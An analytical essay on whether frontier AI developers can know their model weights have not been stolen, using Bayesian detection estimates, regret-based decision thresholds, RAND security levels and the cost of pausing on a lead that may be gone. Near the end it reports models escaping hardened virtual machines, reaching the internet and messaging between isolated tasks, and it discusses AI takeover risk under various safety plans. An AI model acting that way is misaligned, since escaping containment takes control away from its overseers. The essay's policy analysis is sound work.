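# Wrongly assuming an AI model is secret versus wrongly assuming it was stolen: what each error costs

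## Why a developer cannot be sure its model is still secret

A small number of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable AI models of their time. The companies with the strongest ones, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, keep them on computers they control. Customers send questions and get answers, but they never receive a copy of the model. A rival state that cannot build an equal model therefore has a reason to steal one. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important work on AI security.

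Copying a model's files leaves the originals in place, so after a theft the developer still has its model and its customers notice no change. The developer then has to plan without knowing whether a rival has a copy. Its plans depend heavily on its lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. If the developer believes it is a year ahead, it may use part of that year to slow down and make the model safer, which makes sense only if it really is a year ahead. If it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the model has already been stolen, it may hurry or stop spending money on guarding it.

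### What a thief gets and what it still needs

Current AI models consist of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers become useful. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model.

Stealing a model saves the thief the cost of training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The same report points out that someone with stolen weights could remove the safeguards, and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational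 pressure that gives a company reason to be careful. The developer could not monitor the copy, correct its faults or recall it.

To use stolen weights, according to RAND, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). Many employees have to know the architecture, it takes up little space, and a thief might work it out from the weights. Neither requirement would stop a state from running a few copies. But running the model for millions of users, or as thousands of research assistants, takes data centres full of advanced chips, which a thief does not get by stealing the weights.

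The weights also do not contain the know-how for building the next model. In a separate study, RAND treats this know-how, which it calls algorithmic insights, as a distinct secret and judges it harder to protect than the weights because it is so widely spread. A rival that copied one version of the weights without the know-how, and then lost access, starts to fall behind again once the developer trains a better model, although the stolen one may help its engineers with their own research. If the rival has continuing access and can copy each new version, the developer may never regain its lead.

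The model may also be one the public has never seen. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the main danger to the United States is the theft of internal models, which companies develop, test and use privately. A developer's lead depends on these models. Outsiders would also struggle to recognise a stolen copy of a model they have never used.

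### Theft and distillation

American complaints about Chinese copying often concern distillation, in which a rival puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The technique is common and has many legitimate uses. The rival's model picks up some of the stronger model's skills, but the rival never holds the stronger model's weights.

Large-scale distillation is publicly documented, mainly in a joint advisory that the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published in September. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable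 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies regard distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That must be a mistake of some kind, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The general finding does not depend on this entry, since the agencies describe campaigns by six companies against a long list of models.

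The advisory is evidence that others have a motive to steal a developer's weights, but it is little evidence that anyone has done so. Distillation goes through the developer's own service, so the developer can look for signs of it in account and traffic records. A thief who copies the weights may never use that service. Distillation also makes it harder to infer theft from a competitor's model. If a Chinese company released a model surprisingly close to the American frontier, with some similar phrasing, the explanation could be stolen weights or distillation, which the agencies say shortens development times significantly. Good research could also explain at least the speed of development.

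### The public record

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state or anyone else has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light by early December 2026.

RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the best models of its day leaked permanently: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both companies had already shared the weights with some outsiders, so the leaks were closer to breaches of trust than to break-ins. The public learned of both because copies appeared openly on the internet, but an intelligence service would have every reason to keep its copy secret.

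There have been other kinds of break-in. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about the company's technology. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then on limited release, through a contractor's access. Being able to use the model is different from having its weights, but the incident shows that a company can lose control of who reaches its most sensitive system.

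In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, claimed to be 90% sure that Chinese spies were inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report in Malayalam by the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). This is one person's estimate, and a spy on the staff would not necessarily have copied a model. There is stronger evidence that a capable state could steal a model if it tried. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. Such agencies have guarded secrets against foreign states for decades, while AI companies have only recently had to.

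### How well developers guard their weights

The usual measure of security is a five-level scale that RAND drew up after interviewing 32 experts. It grades a system by the strongest attacker the system would probably stop, and each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Security level | Attacks the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who strike at random |
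| 2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is the one that matters for a rival state. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at level 3 or just below it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives a full account of the story. The newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said on the record that neither is fully at level 3. Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic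 objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

That objection is fair for the exact grade, but less so for the general picture. In a risk report of August 2026, which Faisal also describes, Anthropic said that its safeguards were not meant to handle sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. A company has little to gain from admitting this, so the admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous sources. Money would not close the gap quickly, since Bengio and colleagues expect that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

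A low security level means that an attempted theft would be more likely to succeed, but it is not evidence that anyone has attempted one. The scale also concerns stopping attackers, while a developer asking whether its model is still secret needs to know how likely it is that it would have noticed a theft. The two are related to some extent. RAND's model system for level 3 automatically detects unusual activity around the weights, but only the level 4 system adds hardware protection for the monitoring logs. A clean log is weaker evidence that the model is still secret when an intruder might have been able to alter it.

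### How little silence proves

Most developers, most of the time, have no sign that anyone has taken their weights. How much this should reassure them depends on how often a theft would set off an alarm. They can calculate this reassurance with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

A developer might, for example, put the chance of theft at 30% before checking its alarms. Among 1,000 developers in this position, 300 would have lost their weights to a rival and 700 would not. If alarms catch 20% of thefts and never sound falsely, 60 of the 300 victims hear an alarm and 240 hear nothing. The other 700 also hear nothing, so 240 of the 940 developers that hear no alarm are victims, or about 26%. Hearing no alarm therefore lowers the developer's estimate only from 30% to about 26%, which is hardly enough to change its plans.

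With better detection, hearing nothing is much stronger evidence that the model is still secret. If a developer notices 80% of thefts, only 60 victims hear nothing. Thefts then make up 60 of the 760 cases in which the developer hears nothing, so the chance of theft falls to about 8%.

In general, write *p* for the chance of theft beforehand and *d* for the chance that the developer would notice one. Then

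chance of theft, given silence = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The table applies the formula to other starting points.

| Chance of theft beforehand | After silence, if the developer notices 20% of thefts | If it notices 50% | If it notices 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 23% |

If a developer starts with a 30% estimate that its model has been stolen, seeing no sign of theft can lower that estimate to 1% only if the developer would notice nearly 98% of thefts. No evidence suggests that anyone can detect close to that share of thefts by a leading state.

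Nobody knows what share of model thefts developers detect. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, which suggests the share is low. But RAND also notes that frontier models run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor. A developer cannot work out the share from the thefts it has caught, because it doesn't know how many it missed. Before making a decision, it can hire skilled testers to attempt a theft and see whether its staff notice. But if the testers are less capable than the state they stand in for, the test will overstate the developer's ability to detect a real theft.

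The longer a developer goes without finding signs of theft, the less likely it is that its model was stolen, but the probability falls slowly. Suppose the developer has a one-in-five chance each year of discovering an earlier theft. Starting again from a 30% probability that the model was stolen, three years without a discovery lower it to 18%, and five years to 12%. By then the model is long out of date and no longer gives the developer a lead.

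For anyone outside the company, silence is even weaker evidence that the model is still secret, because the public hears of a theft only if the developer notices it and someone then discloses it. If developers notice 80% of thefts and the public learns of half of those, the public learns of 40% of all thefts, and hearing nothing lowers a 30% suspicion only to about 20%. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains no confirmed case, which is what one would expect if no theft had happened but would not be surprising if one or two had.

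In practice, some alarms are false. If the developer still notices 20% of thefts but also gets a false alarm in 10% of the cases where nothing was taken, silence leaves the chance of theft at about 28% instead of 26%. False alarms have a larger effect on what the developer can conclude from an alarm. An alarm no longer proves theft but raises its probability from 30% to about 46%, so a strange log entry is a reason to investigate and isn't enough to establish that the model was stolen.

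### Why secrecy is harder to confirm than theft

To be sure its model is still secret, a developer would have to rule out a copy anywhere outside its control, and no search can cover everywhere. The most likely places for a copy are computers inside a rival's laboratories and intelligence services, which the developer cannot inspect. A single confirmed copy, however, would prove theft. Investigators might recover the weights from a foreign server, or a defector might hand over a file that matches the original number for number. A rival model that merely sounds similar would not be proof, because the rival could have trained it on the original's outputs, a method called distillation.

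A developer can check its own operations for signs of theft. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the service to customers, and installations that another organisation runs. A thorough check of all five that found nothing would be useful, but it would lower the probability of theft only to the extent that the check was likely to have detected one.

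A government's spy inside a rival's AI programme might report that the programme has the model's weights, which would settle the question for whoever received the report. But AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a developer might go on believing its model was secret after its own government had learned otherwise. A spy is much less help in confirming that a model is still secret, because a spy who has heard nothing about stolen weights may not be among the few people told.

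Proof that a model was stolen also remains valid, because nobody can be confident of recovering every copy of a file. Even a perfect check that a model was still secret, if one existed, would hold only up to the day it was done, since a rival could take the weights the next morning. The next model the developer trains would need its own check.

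## The two errors and the probability at which they balance

A developer that cannot tell whether a rival has its model still has to decide how fast to train the next one, how long to test it and how much to spend guarding it. Its plans will assume either that the current model is still secret or that it was stolen, and either assumption can be wrong.

| | In fact, no rival has the model | In fact, a rival has the model |
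|---|---|---|
| The developer assumes it is secret | Correct | Wrongly assuming secrecy |
| The developer assumes it is stolen | Wrongly assuming theft | Correct |

### What counts as an error

Wrongly assuming secrecy means acting as if no rival has the model when one does, and wrongly assuming theft means acting as if a rival has it when none does. A rival has the model only if it holds a copy of the weights, so distillation does not count. Both definitions apply to one version of the model at one date, so a developer may be right that a rival copied last year's model but wrong to assume it has this year's.

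A developer can reason well and still make either error. In the earlier example, 240 of the 940 developers that heard no alarm had lost their weights to theft. If all 940 assume their models are still secret, those 240 are wrong, even though they have the same evidence as the other 700 and have reasoned just as well.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" have a different meaning in a related debate about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Some strategists propose that the United States and China should deter each other from building it by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that each country would have to judge the other's progress. In his example of a false positive, American officials see China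 stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In his example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new design for AI models. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem.

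The errors Arnold describes concern the rival's own progress, while the errors in the table concern whether the developer's model is secret. A rival could be years behind in its own research and still have a stolen copy. It could also have caught up through its own research without stealing anything, in which case a developer that assumes its model is secret is right but has no lead. Before slowing down, a developer therefore needs to estimate the rival's own progress as well as the likelihood of theft.

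### Belief, probability and presumption

A manager who says "we assume our model is secret" could be expressing a belief that it is secret, an estimate of how probable that is, or a presumption, meaning a working assumption used for planning whatever its probability. A developer that puts the chance of theft at 26% would ordinarily say it believes its model is secret. It might still presume theft when deciding whether to replace its staff's passwords, because replacing them costs little compared with the damage a spy could do with a working one. Similarly, a judge in a criminal case may think a defendant is probably guilty but must still treat the defendant as innocent until the evidence reaches the required standard.

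Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the evidence needed to accept a scientific hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. People should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they set off the first atomic bomb. The same reasoning applies to adopting or overturning a presumption, so a developer needs stronger evidence that its model is secret before accepting a year's delay on that assumption than before accepting a week's.

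Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid the issue by reporting a probability and letting others decide what to do about it, because settling on a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

Jeffrey (1956) disagreed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Suppose that tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too weak for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. Accepting or rejecting the hypothesis would serve only one of them, but both could use its probability. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. He admitted that this view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that the lack of one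 might be fatal to it.

Jeffrey's arrangement is clearly better for a developer. If its security team reports a 26% chance of theft, the people who set the pace of training, replace the passwords and decide whether to warn the government can each apply their own threshold. They can't do that if the team reports only that the model is secret, because all three decisions then have to rest on the same verdict.

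Rudner's point still matters in two ways. First, somebody has to act, and doubt does not lower the stakes. In one of Jeffrey's own examples, a skater who is 80% sure the ice will hold still falls all the way in if it breaks. Second, value judgments can affect the probability itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes a case that the philosopher Heather Douglas studied, in which experts disagreed over whether tissue samples from rats exposed to dioxin were benign or cancerous. How cautiously to classify the doubtful samples depended partly on the harm that would follow from underestimating the danger. A security analyst faces much the same choice when classing an odd log entry as harmless or suspicious, so a reported 26% is hard to interpret unless the report also explains how the team treats doubtful entries.

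According to the same encyclopedia entry, Isaac Levi suggested that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of evidence when they join it. An AI company could likewise set its thresholds before anyone suspects a theft, when nobody yet has a stake in a particular answer.

### Why an error costs nothing without an act

Jeffrey also explained that the loss from an error depends on what people do because of it. The statement that a vaccine contains no live virus doesn't specify what the vaccine is for, so nobody can work out the loss from wrongly accepting it without knowing which acts depend on it. Likewise, we can't assign losses to the cells of the table above until the developer specifies what it would do under each assumption.

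Suppose a developer has promised its regulator to test every new model for six months, guards all its weights to the same standard, and trains as fast as its supply of chips allows. Its managers disagree about whether a rival has the latest model, but the company will do the same things for the next year whichever side wins. If a rival does have the weights, the theft may cause great harm, but the mistaken belief that the model is secret adds nothing to that harm. Paying investigators to find the answer wouldn't help the company plan, although its government might want to know.

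The harm of a theft is therefore different from the harm of misjudging whether one happened, and only the second bears on which presumption to adopt. Decision theorists measure this second harm as regret. They give each outcome a loss, a number for how bad it is. Regret is the loss from the chosen policy minus the loss from the policy that would have been best given the truth.

### Deriving the break-even probability

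A developer that believes it is ahead can use its lead to slow down, test the model and make it safer while still expecting to stay ahead, or it can race. The losses below are invented to show the structure of the problem, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Loss if the model is secret | Loss if the model is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 70 |
| Race | 40 | 45 |

Racing causes a loss of 40 from rushed deployment, whether the model is secret or a rival has a copy. The other losses come from giving up some or all of the developer's lead. Slowing down loses 10 if the model is secret, because the developer gives up a little of its lead, and 70 if a rival has a copy, because it gives up nearly all of it. Racing against a rival with a copy also gives up a little of the lead, which adds 5 to the 40 for a total loss of 45.

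If the model is secret, the best policy is to slow down. A developer that wrongly assumes theft races instead, and its regret is *F* = 40 − 10 = 30. If the model is stolen, the best policy is to race. A developer that wrongly assumes secrecy slows down instead, and its regret is *S* = 70 − 45 = 25.

Now write *p* for the probability of theft. Acting on theft is a mistake only if the model is secret, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, so its expected regret is (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting on secrecy is a mistake only if the model is stolen, so its expected regret is *pS*. Acting on theft is the better choice when

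*pS* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *S*) > *F*, and so

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *S*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which the two policies have the same expected loss. In the example it is 30/55, or about 55%. A developer that puts the chance of theft at 26% should slow down, because its expected loss is about 26 if it slows down and 41 if it races. At 70% it should race, because its expected loss is 43.5 if it races and 52 if it slows down.

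The largest loss in the table, 70, occurs when a developer slows down although a rival has the model. Slowing down adds only 25 of that loss, because the developer would still lose 45 by racing. A modest suspicion of theft is therefore not enough to justify racing. Comparing the total losses from the two mistakes, 40 and 70, would wrongly put the break-even probability of theft at 40/110, or 36%. A developer that used this threshold and thought theft was 45% likely would race and expect to lose about 42, when it could have slowed down and expected to lose 37.

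Jeffrey pointed out that to choose between two acts, it is enough to know the ratios of certain differences between the outcomes' values. Doubling every number in the table leaves the break-even probability at 55%. Adding 100 to both losses in the right-hand column, to represent a theft that is disastrous whatever the developer does, also leaves it at 55%. So although the prospect of disaster is a strong reason to prevent theft, it is not in itself a reason to presume that theft has happened.

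The same rule appears in law and medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If the two errors are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 50%. The entry notes that this simple version leaves out the benefits of correct decisions. Regret includes them because it compares each mistake with the correct decision.

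In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) derive a doctor's threshold for treating a patient from two regrets, each rated by the doctor from 0 to 100: failing to give a treatment that the patient needed, and giving one that the patient did not need. A doctor who answers 60 and 30 should treat when the probability of disease is above 30/90, or 33%. A developer's managers could answer similar questions about theft, ideally before they knew which answer favoured their own plans. Estimating the probability of theft to compare with the threshold would be harder, because developers have no record of past thefts to learn from, whereas doctors can use a prediction model built on past patients.

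Managers may also find it easier to agree on the ratio of the two losses than on the size of each, and they need only the ratio.

| *S* compared with *F* | Break-even probability of theft |
|---|---|
| One third as large | 75% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 33% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

A developer with a 26% suspicion of theft should act on it only if *S* is more than about 2.8 times *F*. The developer doesn't need an exact probability if all its experts' estimates fall on the same side of the break-even. For example, if the estimates run from 10% to 40% and the break-even is 55%, they all support slowing down. If the estimates fall on both sides, the developer may need a decision rule that doesn't require a single probability.

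The formula works only if *F* and *S* are both positive. If racing against a rival with a copy cost 80 instead of 45, slowing down would be best whether or not the model was secret, so the probability of theft would not affect the decision. The same was true for the developer with the six-month promise. The formula also requires the probability of theft to be the same under both policies. If one policy makes theft more likely, as spending less on security would, the developer needs a separate probability for each.

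### Whose losses count

The example did not specify who suffers the losses. A company, its government and the rest of the world would weigh a lost lead and a rushed deployment differently, so each has its own break-even probability.

A company will probably count too little of the harm from rushing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the hazard it would count under a common rule set in the labs' joint interest. When they race, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The common rule would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. The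 75% comes from another group's scenario and is not an estimate, so the model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. In Gan's main calculation, competition for the prize explains about two thirds of the difference in risk, and the hazard each lab ignores explains the rest.

Even the common rule leaves out everyone who has no stake in a lab. Counting what they would lose in a catastrophe would favour going slower still, while counting what customers gain from better AI would favour going faster. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also leaves these people out, since a disaster costs its two rival firms only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted the losses to society. When the danger is high enough, though, racing at full speed is no longer an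 equilibrium even for these firms.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of a catastrophe deters nobody from racing. The catastrophe would hit every racer alike, so its size cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy. It also cancels out of the break-even formula if a developer thinks a catastrophe is equally likely whatever it does, because a loss that is the same under both policies adds nothing to either regret. A developer that wanted to race anyway would find this belief convenient, but it is probably false for a company at the frontier. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a leading developer's own speed adds to the danger.

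Security failures also harm outsiders. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) considers firms that risk a breach by deploying AI. If the harm to outsiders is *e* times the firm's own loss, the total damage is 1 + *e* times that loss. A firm that counts only its own loss therefore counts half the damage when *e* = 1.

A government has reasons to give more weight to the lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss what other countries might fear if only the United States had AI that outperformed humans at most cognitive tasks. These fears include new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and, at worst, a threat to their survival as states. An American government could fear the same from a rival that had stolen such a model. Patell and Guest stress that these capabilities are speculative, and that lasting dominance would require the leading state to make retaliation against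 it bearable. They also distinguish a threat to one country's existence from a threat to humanity's, as does Arnold, who says that a country's loss of its powers is bad for its people but not as bad as human extinction. Officials who call both dangers "existential" may give them the same weight.

Companies can also adopt the national point of view. In a policy essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape its rules and norms. A company that sincerely holds this view will see losing the lead as worse than losing revenue alone, although the view also suits its commercial interests.

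The next table reworks the invented example from these points of view. The weights are invented too.

| Whose losses | Secret: slow down / race | Stolen: slow down / race | *F* | *S* | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 / 40 | 70 / 45 | 30 | 25 | 55% |
| A company that counts half the harm from rushing | 10 / 20 | 70 / 25 | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| A government that counts a lost lead one and a half times | 15 / 40 | 105 / 47.5 | 25 | 57.5 | 30% |
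| The world, if it counts a lost lead at half | 5 / 40 | 35 / 42.5 | – | – | None: slowing down is always better |

The lead has less weight in the world's row because one country's loss from falling behind is partly another's gain. It should have more weight if the rival were likely to strip out the model's safeguards or use the model to dominate other countries, because the world's losses would then be closer to the government's.

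With a 26% chance of theft, the company in the table should race and the government should want it to slow down. They have the same evidence and neither has miscalculated, so sharing intelligence would end the disagreement only if it changed the probability. Better alarms might end it. If the developer would notice 80% of thefts instead of 20%, hearing no alarm would put the chance of theft at 8%, and the company would have reason to slow down too.

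## How wrongly assuming secrecy can spend a lead that is gone

Many people who worry about AI safety plan to get ahead of the competition and then spend the lead on safety. If a rival has secretly copied the model, the lead may be gone before the developer spends it. How much the developer regrets the mistake depends on how much of the supposed lead it spends and what the rival does meanwhile.

### Getting ahead in order to slow down

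Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for the plan in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and then improve from human level to far above it, perhaps within about a year. He argued that every month of lead would matter for safety in that period, because a developer in a tight race would have to abandon caution, while one with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on controlling its systems. He also thought American labs guarded their secrets so badly that they were on course to lose the lead.

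*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares several plans for dealing with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. The plans differ in who is willing to act and in how much time that leaves for safety work.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
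| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company that spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | No figure |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and at 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These are one researcher's estimates. The plans differ in political support as well as time, so the gap doesn't measure how much extra time alone would reduce the risk.

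An undetected theft would do the most damage to Plans B and C, which rely on a lead to give them time. Plan A gets its ten years from an agreement instead, although a country with a secret copy of the best model could cheat more easily. Under Plan D, the company would not use much of its lead for safety anyway, so a mistake about the size of that lead would change little.

*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft roadmap for a company following Plan C. The roadmap assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company keeps improving its models until they can automate both AI research and technical safety work. Then it pauses and spends most of the lead on making them trustworthy, keeping some in reserve for when it hands the work over to them. It pauses this late because more capable models get more safety work done in each month of the pause. But a model that can automate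 AI research is also the one a rival would most like to steal, so the company would be stopping just when a theft would speed up its rival the most. According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C even if all goes well.

### How much lead there is to spend

The best public evidence on the lead over China comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because Chinese companies make the strongest ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open model's score and counted the days since a public closed model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. That gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better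 open model appears.

Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. This may be because developers can tune a model to public questions, which would make the gap on public tests look too small.

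All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company has used a better model internally for three months, a public gap of three months means its true lead is about six. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, which would shrink the difference, but the unreleased American models are still a reason to think the true lead is larger than public scores show.

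Public scores are also a poor test for theft. Moonshot's public models could be three months behind while a Chinese intelligence agency holds a copy of a model that an American company finished last week.

Even a lead of three or four months would cover only part of the time that people want for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate so that they can gain this time without giving up the American lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so slowing down for long enough probably requires an agreement with China.

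So far companies have used up very little of their lead. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted eleven days, about 12% of the gap that Raschka measured. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how, after the incident, OpenAI moved training into an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

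A pause can also shorten a lead by less than the length of the pause, because other research may continue. Lifland reports a model in which postponing one large training run by six weeks, without stopping research, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Requiring developers to wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if they complied throughout the period of rapid progress.

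Wrongly assuming secrecy does little harm when the pause is this short. If a theft had already wiped out OpenAI's lead in September, the pause would have left it at most about eleven days behind. The mistake becomes serious when a company pauses for months, as Plan C recommends.

### How a pause turns into a deficit

Suppose a developer believes it leads by six months and decides to spend four of them on safety instead of improving its models' general abilities. The developer doesn't know that a rival has stolen a recent version and needs only one more month to match the current model.

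| | What the developer believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Lead at the start | 6 months | 1 month |
| Time spent on safety | 4 months | 4 months |
| Lead at the end | 2 months | 3 months behind |

The rival catches up after the first of the developer's four months of safety work, and the developer falls behind over the other three. The theft alone reduced its lead by five months, whatever it did next. The mistaken belief set it back another four, because a developer that knew the truth and kept going would still be one month ahead. The regret is therefore the harm of being three months behind instead of one month ahead, minus the benefit of the safety work.

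The deficit would be larger if the stolen model helped the rival's researchers. If it made them 25% faster, they would make five months of progress during the pause, and the developer would end up four months behind. Discovering the theft early would reduce the deficit, which is one reason to slow down in stages. Without the rival's speedup, a developer that discovered the theft after two months and resumed immediately would be only one month behind.

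The example also assumes that the rival can make progress without the developer. A rival that has relied on copying has nothing new to copy while the developer pauses. If its own researchers work at a quarter of the developer's speed, they make as much progress in a four-month pause as the developer would in one month, which is only just enough to catch up. The roadmap for Plan C makes the same point about a world where American security is bad and leaked models drive most of China's progress. Slowing down early in that world is "basically free", and American companies might do best to go only as fast as China would go without them.

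This reverses the usual advice, since bad security becomes a reason to go slower. A developer also needs to know more than whether its model was stolen, because the same stolen copy could leave it three months behind one rival but level with another. The US agencies' account of distillation suggests that several Chinese companies depend partly on American models, but those companies also do strong research of their own. If a stolen model could automate AI research, a rival that used to depend on copying might no longer need to copy.

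### Levin's 17 months

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, gave a more detailed example in an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, on that site. Habryka doubted that protecting model weights makes a race less intense, partly because uncertainty about a rival's models can drive racing.

In Levin's example, developer X has a model that can automate 90% of AI research tasks. At full speed, X expects to train a better model in four months, then use that one to train a basically superintelligent model in four more. Its rival Y has a fifth of the computing power, so X estimates that each step would take Y about 20 months, though it could take anywhere from 5 to 80. Without X's weights, Y would first have to build a model as good as X's, which would take about 18 months and probably at least 12.

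Levin then adds up the low ends of the ranges, since X wants to know how much time it can count on. If Y doesn't have the weights, X can count on 17 months (12 + 5) to manage an advance that would take 8 months at full speed. It can put more than half its computing power into safety and has time to negotiate with Y. If Y does have the weights, X can count on only 5 months.

The sum is correct but leaves out one of Y's two steps. The range of 5 to 80 months applies to each step, so a cautious estimate of 5 months for each gives Y 10 months to get from X's model to superintelligence. X can then count on 22 months without the theft and 10 with it. The theft still takes 12 months from X, but X still has the time it needs at full speed.

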